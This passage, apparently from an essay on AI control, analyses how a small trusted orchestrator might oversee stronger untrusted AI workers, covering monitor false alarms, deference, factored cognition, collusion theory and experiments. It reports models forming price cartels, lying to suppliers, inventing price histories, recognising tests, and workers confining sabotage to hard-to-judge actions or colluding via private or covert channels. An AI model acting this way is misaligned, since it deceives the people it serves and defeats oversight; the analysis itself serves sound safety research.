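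Backdoor Code is less discouraging than its figure suggests. Stronger opponents did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Among the programs that worked, the stronger models' faults were no harder to spot. Even the strongest opponents succeeded in at most about half of their attempts against the weakest guards, so the 10.0% estimate seems to depend on extending the fitted trend to stronger models.

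All four games are much simpler than supervising an organisation. The opponents followed instructions to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently. The hidden faults were in short programs, whereas a real fault could span several files. The debaters always opposed each other, but real ones might cooperate to mislead the judge. The estimates for nested oversight treat the steps as independent, but a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more likely.

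An orchestrator must also succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues note that if one failure means permanent loss of control, even a small risk adds up. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of avoiding failure drops to half after 69 occasions.

### Most alarms are false

In Mafia and Wargames, the guard knows there is an opponent. Most of the work an orchestrator sees is ordinary, which makes its alarms much harder to interpret. Suppose the booking firm's workers complete 10,000 subtasks, five of them harmful, and the orchestrator catches 80% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

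| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | about 200 | about 9,795 | 9,995 |
| Total | about 204 | about 9,796 | 10,000 |

Only 4 of about 204 alarms are real, or roughly one in 50. Harmful subtasks are so rare in this example that even a competent orchestrator with a low false-alarm rate raises far more false alarms than real ones. Catching all five harmful subtasks would hardly change the proportion, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to about 4 in 24.

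Engineers could sort the real alarms from the false ones by investigating each one. An orchestrator that must act alone needs a response that is worthwhile even though about 98% of alarms are false. It can't shut down a worker after every alarm, because each of the firm's 20 workers would set off about ten false ones. It could hold back the flagged subtasks, which would delay only 2% of the work. Holding them back makes sense if preventing one harmful subtask is worth more than wrongly delaying 50 harmless ones. That is probably true for a possible leak of customer data, but not for a request for slightly more computing than needed.

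The orchestrator could also check the flagged subtasks again. If the second check had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would leave about seven alarms, three of them real. But nearly two of the five harmful subtasks would get through, instead of one. If the same model repeats the check, its mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since a harmless change that looked suspicious the first time will probably look suspicious again.

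The firm also cannot count on a fixed catch rate. A worker that recognises which actions are hard to judge could limit its misbehaviour to those. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also describes tests in which several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving frontier models are weakening.

### Deferring to the more capable worker

When an orchestrator raises an alarm, the worker can explain why its action was harmless. In the example above, that explanation would be true about 98% of the time, so the orchestrator would have good reason to accept it. The danger is that it would also accept the explanation in the few cases where the action was harmful.

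Recchia and colleagues studied this kind of deference in people. In their first experiment, 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, then discussed each question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by copying the answers the model gave when asked directly, but that would have meant accepting all of its mistakes.

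Some participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. That might be more useful than a higher average if the overseer's main job is to catch rare failures. The result was exploratory, though, and the model contradicted itself often enough for people to notice, which a more capable deceiver might not do.

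In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read an answer written by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. This research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think the participants may have grown more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the answer, even a part that didn't settle the question. Some participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by the model, but it did not improve their accuracy.

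A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the others, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that people do better without the model's answer, but their results suggest that the answer added little once people could do their own research.

An orchestrator might try to resist this bias by making its own estimate first. At the booking firm, it could decide how much computing a job should need before reading the worker's request. That would leave a record of any change to the estimate, but it may not be enough. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants recorded their own view before they saw the model's answer, and they still deferred to it.

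These experiments tested people, so they don't measure how strongly an AI orchestrator would defer. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence about AI judges, from panels of three to seven models that discussed their verdicts. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, a minority with the right verdict switched to the majority's more often than a minority with the wrong one did. The reverse was true in panels of different models. This difference is a reason not to rely on several copies of the same orchestrator, but even the mixed panels did not significantly improve accuracy.

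## What does splitting the work hide, and from whom?

An orchestrator that can't judge a whole database redesign may be able to judge it one small piece at a time. Splitting the work also limits what each worker knows, so a worker with its own aim has less chance to steer the result towards that aim. But splitting can also hide a problem from honest workers, and it hides much of what the workers do from the orchestrator.

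### Hard thinking in small steps

Factored cognition owes much to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and to Ought, a non-profit that tested the idea. Ought (2018) described its aim as dividing hard questions into small pieces for "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

In 2016, Christiano imagined a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". To choose between two designs for a city's transit system, Hugh could ask one copy to compare their costs and another to compare their usefulness, and each copy could divide its question again. No copy has to think for long, but together they can do far more thinking than one person. Christiano considered HCH the best available precise definition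 of a person's enlightened judgment, but didn't know whether a practical version would be as capable as the models inside it.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, several copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model and can take on slightly harder questions.

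They tried the method on five toy tasks. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model must find where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, the method divides the question into two: where the item is after ten shuffles, and where an item starting from that place would be after ten more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of solved examples.

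However, a hand-written program divided the problems, so the experiment doesn't show that people or models can divide real ones. Christiano and colleagues also thought that copies of a model would be easier to coordinate than people because nobody would have to manage their incentives or conflicting preferences, but operators can't assume this about untrusted workers.

### People who each saw a small part

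Ought tested factored cognition with human participants. At first, they divided a task and solved the pieces, but any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subtasks. In 2019, Ought switched to dividing the work of checking an answer.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game about album reviews. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a review, but could read only 650 characters of it, never the whole text. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and a different judge had to choose between the experts' answers to each one.

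The method did not prove reliable. Participants and staff found it hard to divide questions well. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question.

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler test with film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert made a true or false claim about a review and supported it with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge rated a single step without seeing the others, and a claim passed only if every step did. With two layers of argument, this procedure accepted one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. It was 69% accurate, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%.

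Some mistakes came directly from the judges' narrow view. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and quotations calling them "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The rest of the review made it clear that they were older, but that evidence was too spread out for a short quotation to convey. Unlike in an obfuscated argument, the faulty step was easy to see, but a judge could still miss the flaw because the evidence against it was outside the quotations.

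Groups whose members took turns working on mathematics problems also struggled, although a comment on *solving math problems by relay* cautions that the cause may have been the problems, the teams or the software. Ought later applied factored cognition in Elicit, its AI research assistant.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about untrusted workers. In the album game, the judges could read only part of the material, while the dishonest expert could read all of it. A trusted orchestrator would reverse this by keeping full access for itself and showing the untrusted workers only part.

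### A million steps without an error

A later experiment with language models succeeded much more clearly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or just over a million.

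Each worker made only one move. For every move, several copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, proposed an answer, and the system accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of any other. If each copy is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the required lead. A worker that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would almost certainly make one somewhere in a million moves. With a required lead of three votes, a wrong move wins only about once in a billion, so the whole solution has about a 99.9% chance of being correct.

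The system solved the puzzle without an error. It also threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were signs that a copy had become confused. Throwing them away mattered because the calculation assumes that the copies make independent mistakes, and on a few moves they tended to make the same one. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Copies that deliberately favoured the same wrong answer would defeat the vote.

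Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the workers only had to carry it out. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this finely, or would take an infeasible amount of computation if they were.

### Does a narrow view make a worker safer?

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that such small steps could also make AI safer, since they limit both what a model sees and what it can influence. Applied to an orchestrator, the argument has four premises:

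- A worker sees only the part of the task that the orchestrator gives it.
- The worker can't tell from this part how it serves the whole.
- A worker that can't tell this has less chance to steer the whole.
- The orchestrator can find parts that are small enough to hide the whole without spoiling the work.

Some kinds of sabotage are harder when the worker doesn't know which jobs matter. Suppose only one in ten jobs at the booking firm offers a chance to do serious damage, and the orchestrator catches half the sabotaged jobs. A worker that knows which job matters can sabotage that one and has an even chance of success. Without that knowledge, it would have to sabotage all ten to be sure of including the right one, and would escape notice only about once in a thousand times (1/2^10).

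But some misconduct doesn't require knowledge of the whole task. A worker seeking excess computing power, for example, only has to know how to request it. Narrow context would do little to prevent this, or to stop budgets and access rights from slowly growing, which can happen without any bad intent.

A capable worker may also infer what it hasn't been told. A database query that matches guests with their card payments reveals a lot about the product, as do file names and code comments. The orchestrator could disguise these, but the worker would then find it harder to write good code. The inference is likely to get easier as the capability gap grows. Meyerson and colleagues' experiment can't show how well secrecy works, because every worker received the overall strategy and the current position of every disc.

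Developers often give workers a wide context on purpose. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the main agent has to repeat whatever its subagents need to know. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the main agent and its subagents start with the same context so that the system can reuse earlier computation. Workers can also recover missing context through shared tools. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that found one another through shared infrastructure although their developers meant them to work independently. At the booking firm, a worker with access to the whole code repository could look up what the orchestrator left out of the worker's instructions.

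Dividing the work can also make it worse. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single models did better than teams on questions that require linking several facts when both had the same reasoning budget. In one team design, each worker handled a single step but still received the original question, the full plan and the results of earlier steps, so even giving workers extensive context may not make up for the division.

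Christiano and colleagues likewise acknowledge that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They address this by dividing problems only during training. The finished model can treat a problem as a whole, which helps its performance but means it no longer has a narrow view.

Deciding how to divide the work may be the hardest step. Ought (2018) expected these decisions to be critical to both the promise and the challenge of factored cognition. In the toy tasks and the Towers of Hanoi, people had already made most of them. Some evidence suggests that models can learn to make them. Wu and Lu's small planner gained most of its advantage from dividing tasks well, and Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from models that divided long multiplications themselves. But neither study's models had to hide the purpose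 of the work from the workers while still giving them tasks they could do.

If the orchestrator can't find a good division, asking a stronger untrusted worker for help would defeat the purpose of splitting the task. The worker that plans the division sees the whole task and can influence what information the other models get. Christiano and colleagues did expect people to delegate even the choice of subquestions once the model became sophisticated enough.

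### What honest workers and the orchestrator miss

Suppose the booking firm's engineers want to know why guests abandon their bookings. The orchestrator asks one worker to write a query that returns the full record of each abandoned booking, including the guest's name. It asks a second worker to save the results in the website's logs. For an unrelated job, it asks a third worker to send those logs to an outside company that tracks software errors. Each worker follows a reasonable instruction, but together they send guests' names to the outside company. A worker that saw all three jobs might have objected.

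Narrow context therefore removes a safeguard, because a well-behaved model can refuse to cause harm only if it can recognise the harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who split a harmful project into tasks that looked harmless. A trusted orchestrator wouldn't do this deliberately, but it could do so by mistake, as in the example of the logs, and its workers would be no more able to notice. Operators also can't assume that models that behave well individually will do so in a group. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

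The orchestrator loses information as well. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design in which it receives a worker's result but not the worker's reasoning. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, which is especially useful for a small model. But the reasoning may be the only place where a shortcut or a reason for seeking more access appears. The operators could save the reasoning for the orchestrator to read when something looks suspicious, but the orchestrator would have to notice that from the result alone.

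### Hiding information from a checker

Operators can also restrict what a checker sees, to make its judgment more independent. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, tested this with a team of agents that writes documents. Three of its roles do most of the writing and checking:

| Role | Task | Sees the sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Write and revise the draft | Yes |
| Corroborator | Check that the sources support every claim | Yes |
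| Critic | Judge whether the draft is complete and convincing | No |

The Critic works without the sources because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. The Critic has no tool for opening the sources, whereas a person could break a rule against looking at them. A draft goes to the Critic only after the Corroborator has approved it. If the draft scores below 85 out of 100, the Composer revises it using the comments.

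The system completed 69% of 474 small projects. The Corroborator found unsupported claims in 381 of the 733 documents it checked, or 52%. In 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts.

In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review from search results that didn't contain enough information. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. A later draft that only listed the search results scored 28. The Composer then refused to invent a review and suggested four alternatives, which scored 85. Waites attributes the refusal to the structure of the organisation, since nobody had told the Composer to refuse. However, its instructions did forbid fabrication, which could explain the refusal on its own.

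The other results are also hard to interpret. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of genuine quality control, but a coin toss would produce the same split. The Critic both set the target and measured the improvement, so the Composer may just have learned what the Critic rated highly. The Corroborator rejected six consecutive drafts about the system itself. Waites attributes the rejections to incomplete documentation, even where the features described did exist. A checker with incomplete information can therefore reject true claims along with false ones.

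Waites acknowledges that the study had no control group. Without a version in which the Critic could read the sources, the study can't show whether hiding them helped. All the agents used models from the Claude 4.5 family, a person supervised the work, and the system drafted the paper about itself with access to theories of how such organisations should behave. The study also didn't include a worker trying to deceive the others.

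### Dividing 20 workers by function or by project

Suppose the booking firm has five projects: faster pages, group bookings, a new payment provider, a mobile app and a move to cheaper servers. Each needs database work, programming, testing and releases. The orchestrator could divide its 20 workers by function, with five specialists in each kind of work serving all the projects. Or it could divide them by project, with four workers taking each project from start to finish.

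| Division | Who | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| By function | Each database worker | Guest records and the queries assigned to it | What the website does with the results |
| By function | Each programmer | The code it is changing and the format of the data | Real guest records and the live system |
| By function | Each tester | Finished code running on invented guests | Real guest records and the reason for the change |
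| By function | Each release worker | The live system and the firm's total server use | How most of the code works and who asked for it |
| By function | Orchestrator | All five plans and every handover | The workers' reasoning and most technical details |
| By project | Each worker | Its project's goal, code, data and releases | The other four projects and total server use |
| By project | Orchestrator | All five goals, requests for resources and final results | The workers' reasoning and most steps inside a project |

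Dividing the work by function makes it harder for one worker to do serious harm. Leaking guest records through the website requires access to the records and permission to change the live system, and no worker has both. If the firm divides the work by project and lets each team share its access rights, all 20 workers have both. Dividing by function also gives the orchestrator more to inspect, because each of the five projects passes from database work to programming, testing and release, for 15 handovers in all. But the orchestrator has to write instructions for every handover and may leave out something important.

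Dividing the work by project makes an honest worker more likely to notice a mistake. If the query, the logs and the outside company all belonged to one project, any of its four workers could see that guests' names were about to leave the firm. If the work were divided by function, only the orchestrator could put those facts together, and it is the least capable model in the organisation. But dividing by project makes growth in server use easier to miss, because each team sees only its own share, whereas release workers in a division by function would see the total rise.

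Waites draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, whose parts interact much more within themselves than with one another. The booking firm's projects fit this description better than its functions do, because the query and the page for group bookings have to work together, while neither has much to do with the payment provider. Dividing the work by function hides more from a hostile worker because it separates these connected tasks, but good work depends on the connections between them.

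The firm could combine the two by dividing most of the work by project and reserving guest records and releases for separate workers. The project workers would know what they were building and could object to it, but none of them alone could leak the records through the website. This relies more on access rights than on secrecy, so it would still give some protection if a worker guessed the rest of the plan.

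## When would workers collude instead of checking one another?

Reserving guest records and releases for separate workers protects the booking firm only if those workers don't help each other bypass the restriction. Having workers check one another also fails if they collude.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can readily prevent such collusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks designers would fail to prevent it if the systems were sufficiently capable.

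### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues for picturing advanced AI as many systems doing different tasks, with some checking others, rather than as a single mind with its own goals. Untrustworthy systems might conspire to defeat the checks, but Drexler argues that whether they succeed depends on circumstances that designers control. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats this argument with later comments.

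| | Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many |
| Defectors | A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two actors can exchange information | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, visible to others | Single decisions that others can hardly observe |
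| Common knowledge | All the actors know the circumstances above | Actors don't know the strategic situation |

Drexler adds that good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers has reason to use several different systems to propose answers, use others to criticise them, and limit the connections between the systems.

Developers often fill every role with the same model, as Kim and colleagues did in most of their tests. If the booking firm's 20 workers are copies of one model, they are about as similar as actors can be, so if one picked up a bad goal in training, the others probably did too.

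Similarity between workers also removes much of the protection that comes from having many of them. Suppose a plot fails if any worker reports it, and each of 20 workers has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single worker.

The orchestrator's rules partly determine whether one worker can foil the others' collusion by refusing to join. If releases need every reviewer's approval, one honest reviewer can block a harmful release. If the orchestrator averages three workers' estimates of the computing a job needs, two inflated estimates will raise the budget even when the third is honest. If it used the lowest estimate, all three workers would have to inflate theirs to raise the budget, but some jobs would run short because one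 worker had honestly underestimated.

The orchestrator has more control over communication, since it can pass on all messages itself. But workers that are copies of the same model may not need messages to predict one another, because each can consider what it would do in the others' place. The orchestrator can also prevent workers from rewarding or punishing one another across jobs by giving them no memory of earlier ones, although the firm's code repository would still record who did what. Finally, it can conceal who reviews whom. A worker that doesn't know whether its reviewer is a copy takes a greater risk by hiding a fault.

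### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky considers 20 systems, all much smarter than people, that could do better by cooperating with one another than by betraying one another. He thinks it is hubris for people to expect to set up conditions that prevent this cooperation. Each system could estimate how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People couldn't take part because they can't predict the systems well enough to make their own cooperation depend on what the systems will do.

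Drexler replied that this did not address the proposal's specific conditions, and that rejecting a promising approach would require something like a theorem, not a general appeal to how smart the systems are. Drexler also objected to treating every highly capable system as a mind with a stake in the outcome. A language model that learned to predict text may perform a task extremely well without having a stake in the outcome.

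Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either way, and accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate. He doubted that such systems could do anything powerful enough to protect the world from stronger AI built soon afterwards. Drexler thought they could, by helping people to design, test and build defences first. Yudkowsky also saw a danger in building AIs to detect one another's deceptions, since that requires them to reason about deception. He preferred a system that works on one narrow technical problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. An orchestrator can't use that precaution if its workers have to look for sabotage.

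The disagreement depends largely on how capable the workers are and whether they care about outcomes beyond their own task. Experiments on current models can't settle the question for far more capable ones, but they show that similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic had copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The copies could talk to each other, and they all settled on the same strategy. They then defected at the same time, which reduced their rewards.

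### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Copies can also be poor checks on one another without colluding. Suppose the orchestrator sends a piece of code to three reviewers, each of which misses 40% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a fault only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, all three miss a fault 40% of the time, and the second and third reviews catch nothing that the first missed.

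Real reviewers' mistakes are probably partly correlated. In a simple model, three reviewers each miss 40% of faults. They all catch or all miss each fault in a share c of the total and act independently on the rest, so all three miss a fault with probability 0.4c + 0.064(1 − c). If c is one half, all three miss 23.2% of faults. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because even 100 would miss 20%.

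Because copies tend to make the same choices, they can also make the same mistakes. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. But Anthropic did not measure how often copies overlook the same fault in these tests, so the results don't provide a value for c.

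Another Anthropic experiment had more hopeful results. Researchers used the same model, Mythos Preview, to look for security faults in 15 open-source projects in two ways. In the first, agents worked alone on parts of the code that the researchers had assigned. In the second, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. The solitary agents found 21 faults and the group found 266. Both found 12 of the same faults, so the group missed nine of the 21, although it read and wrote about four times as much text. About half of the faults the group found were outside the code assigned to the solitary agents, and within that code, the two methods found a similar number of faults for the same amount of text. An orchestrator limited to one model might therefore catch more faults by changing the reviewer's instructions and method for a second review than by repeating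 the first.

Reviewers who confer can overlook information that one of them already has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The booking firm's orchestrator should therefore collect each reviewer's findings separately before they see one another's.

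### Two provers who can't talk

Complexity theory gives another reason to question workers separately. The interactive proofs described earlier had one prover, but in 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced a version with two or more. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't exchange messages once the questions begin.

Suppose the booking firm's workers claim that they can fit all the planned releases into three maintenance windows with no conflicting releases in the same window. The orchestrator picks a conflicting pair at random and asks one worker for the windows of both releases. Separately, it asks a second worker for the window of one of the two, also picked at random. It rejects the claim if the first worker puts both releases in the same window, or if the two workers disagree.

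If no such schedule exists, any schedule the second worker uses must put at least one conflicting pair in the same window. When the orchestrator picks that pair, the first worker has to name two different windows, so its answer for at least one of the two releases contradicts the second worker's schedule. The orchestrator has at least an even chance of having asked the second worker about that release. With 100 conflicting pairs, each round therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing a false claim. After 1,000 rounds, a false claim has less than a 1% chance of going undetected.

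If the workers can talk during the questioning, the second can repeat the first one's answer, so they will pass every round. They then act as a single prover that makes up a new answer for each question.

The orchestrator could read a schedule this short itself. Two provers are useful when the full answer is far too long to read. With one prover, an efficient verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle using a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. These claims make up the class PSPACE. In 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that with two provers the verifier can check claims in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Theorists believe NEXP is larger than PSPACE. If the provers can communicate freely, the verifier can again check only claims in PSPACE.

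Copies of one model cause no special difficulty here, since the theorem already allows the provers to plan together before questioning. But it applies only to claims in an exact mathematical form, and "this code has no hidden purpose" is not in that form. It also requires that the provers have no way to communicate during questioning. Workers that share a repository or a log could leave information there for each other, so the orchestrator would have to cut off that access before asking its first question.

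### What it costs to keep a supervisor honest

Workers may also collude with the orchestrator. The economist Jean Tirole analysed the human version of this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The worker's output depends on effort and on how favourable the conditions are, but the owner sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions, and can hide this proof but not forge it.

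In Tirole's model, when conditions are favourable, the worker can produce an acceptable output with little effort, as long as the owner doesn't find out. The worker would therefore pay the supervisor to hide proof that conditions are favourable. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. The owner can also reduce what the worker gains from secrecy by weakening the incentives that apply when there is no proof, but this lowers output when conditions are bad. The owner can do no better by tolerating bribes than by designing contracts that leave no reason for them, though those contracts cost more than they would if the supervisor were incorruptible.

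In a simplified example, a job at the booking firm needs either 60 or 100 units of computing, and the orchestrator grants 100 unless it has evidence that 60 is enough. When 60 is enough, the worker has 40 spare units and could offer another worker up to 40 to hide the evidence. The firm could match that with a reward of 40 for revealing the evidence, but this would use up everything it saved. Capping unproven requests at 80 would leave only 20 spare units to offer, but jobs that needed 100 would run short.

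If training rewarded an AI orchestrator for completed tasks, a worker could influence it by completing them quickly. A worker that did this while asking for a little too much access would be rewarding the orchestrator for not looking closely, even if neither model intended a bribe. Evidence that the orchestrator has good aims would be some protection against this. An orchestrator that its operators trust only because it is weak might be as easy to influence as any other model.

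Tirole's remedy also carries a risk for AI, because training an orchestrator with rewards for evidence of waste could teach it to find waste that isn't there. Tirole assumes the supervisor can't forge evidence, but a language model can misread a log or invent a reason.

### Measuring collusion by regret

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether some members of a cooperative team favour one another at the team's expense. In one task, agents represent software engineers with different skills and free hours. They discuss a list of jobs, then each picks one or skips. The team scores more for completing important jobs, and less for costly assignments or for two agents picking the same job.

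An agent's regret is the reward from the best choice it could have made, given everyone else's choices, minus the reward it received. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two suspects have an average regret of 1 point and the others average 4, the coalition advantage is 3. Separately, a GPT-5.4 judge reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

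In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with runs that had only a public one. They didn't suggest collusion, so if the pair showed signs of pursuing its own aim, in words or actions, the researchers called this "unprompted collusion". In other runs, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The table shows how many of the 19 models passed each threshold.

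| Change from the public channel alone | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained any advantage over the others | 11 models | 15 models |
| The judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 models | 15 models |

The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence, since random variation alone would put about half of the 19 models above zero. The private channel raised the coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so it had no clear effect on actions. It did reliably raise the judge's score, by an average of 0.51, but some of what the score measured may be harmless. In an example that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, one agent tells the other which job it wants and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a cooperative team should.

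"Collusion on paper" means planning to collude in messages but then not carrying out the plan. Kimi K2 agents told to collude gained little even when they could choose before everyone else, although better choices were available. An orchestrator that reads only messages would overestimate the damage in such cases, and would miss workers that favour one another without discussing it.

Results differed among models. With only a private channel, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote brief messages and its judge score didn't change, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more, was more willing to coordinate and scored higher. Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage, even when instructed to collude. Without prompting, larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones. The clearest effect on actions was in GPT-4.1-mini, whose coalition advantage rose by 2.18 over 50 pairs of runs,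 but Nakamura and colleagues chose it for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect.

A colluder's role in the team also affected whether collusion succeeded. In a simulated hospital system, coalitions instructed to collude usually achieved their aims when they included the agent that distributed supplies. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful. At the booking firm, the orchestrator distributes the computing budget, so a worker would gain most by colluding with the orchestrator.

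Limiting communication between workers, as Drexler advises, makes it harder for them to conspire, but also harder for honest workers to correct a lie. Nakamura and colleagues had some agents spread false claims that other agents were unavailable for meetings. When each liar chose a different victim, honest agents often rejected the claims in networks where all agents were at most two links apart, because they could check with others nearby. An orchestrator that heard from every worker could do this checking itself.

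Having workers check one another works only if the orchestrator notices when their reports contradict. In an experiment by Anthropic, an agent had to choose routes using overlapping reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A small trusted orchestrator might do even worse, although warning it that some reports could be false would probably help.

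Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and verifying claims both significantly reduced collusion. Reading messages may not be enough if workers learn to hide their meaning. Researchers have trained pairs of models to communicate covertly on a channel that others can read. Most of the Colosseum teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show how much mixing models would help.

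### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives models a stronger reason to collude. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location as its competitors and tries to make as much money as possible. The models can agree on prices by email.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

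The models could write to a "management" address, but management never intervened. Opus, which Sol had cheated, told Sol that it wouldn't report the scheme because Sol had competed and not committed fraud. When Opus matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty. The conspiracy did collapse, as Drexler would expect of rivals with opposed objectives. But Sol's was the only complaint in this episode, and an orchestrator that relied on such reports would have had to work out for itself that Sol had proposed the agreement and broken it first.

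Andon Labs has run similar tests on successive models. The table combines findings from its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Collusion with competitors |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in the Arena, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations |
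| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, and never took part |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | Did not collude |

The Claude models' tendency to collude fell, rose and fell again from version to version, so a firm can't assume that a new version of a worker will behave like the last one. A lack of collusion also didn't mean the models were honest, since Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented a price history by multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79.

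The models might also have behaved well in the simulation because they knew they were being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo version of the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question.

The booking firm's workers have no profits of their own to protect, but the firm could create a similar motive by giving more work to whichever worker reports the best results.

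### Truces and turf wars

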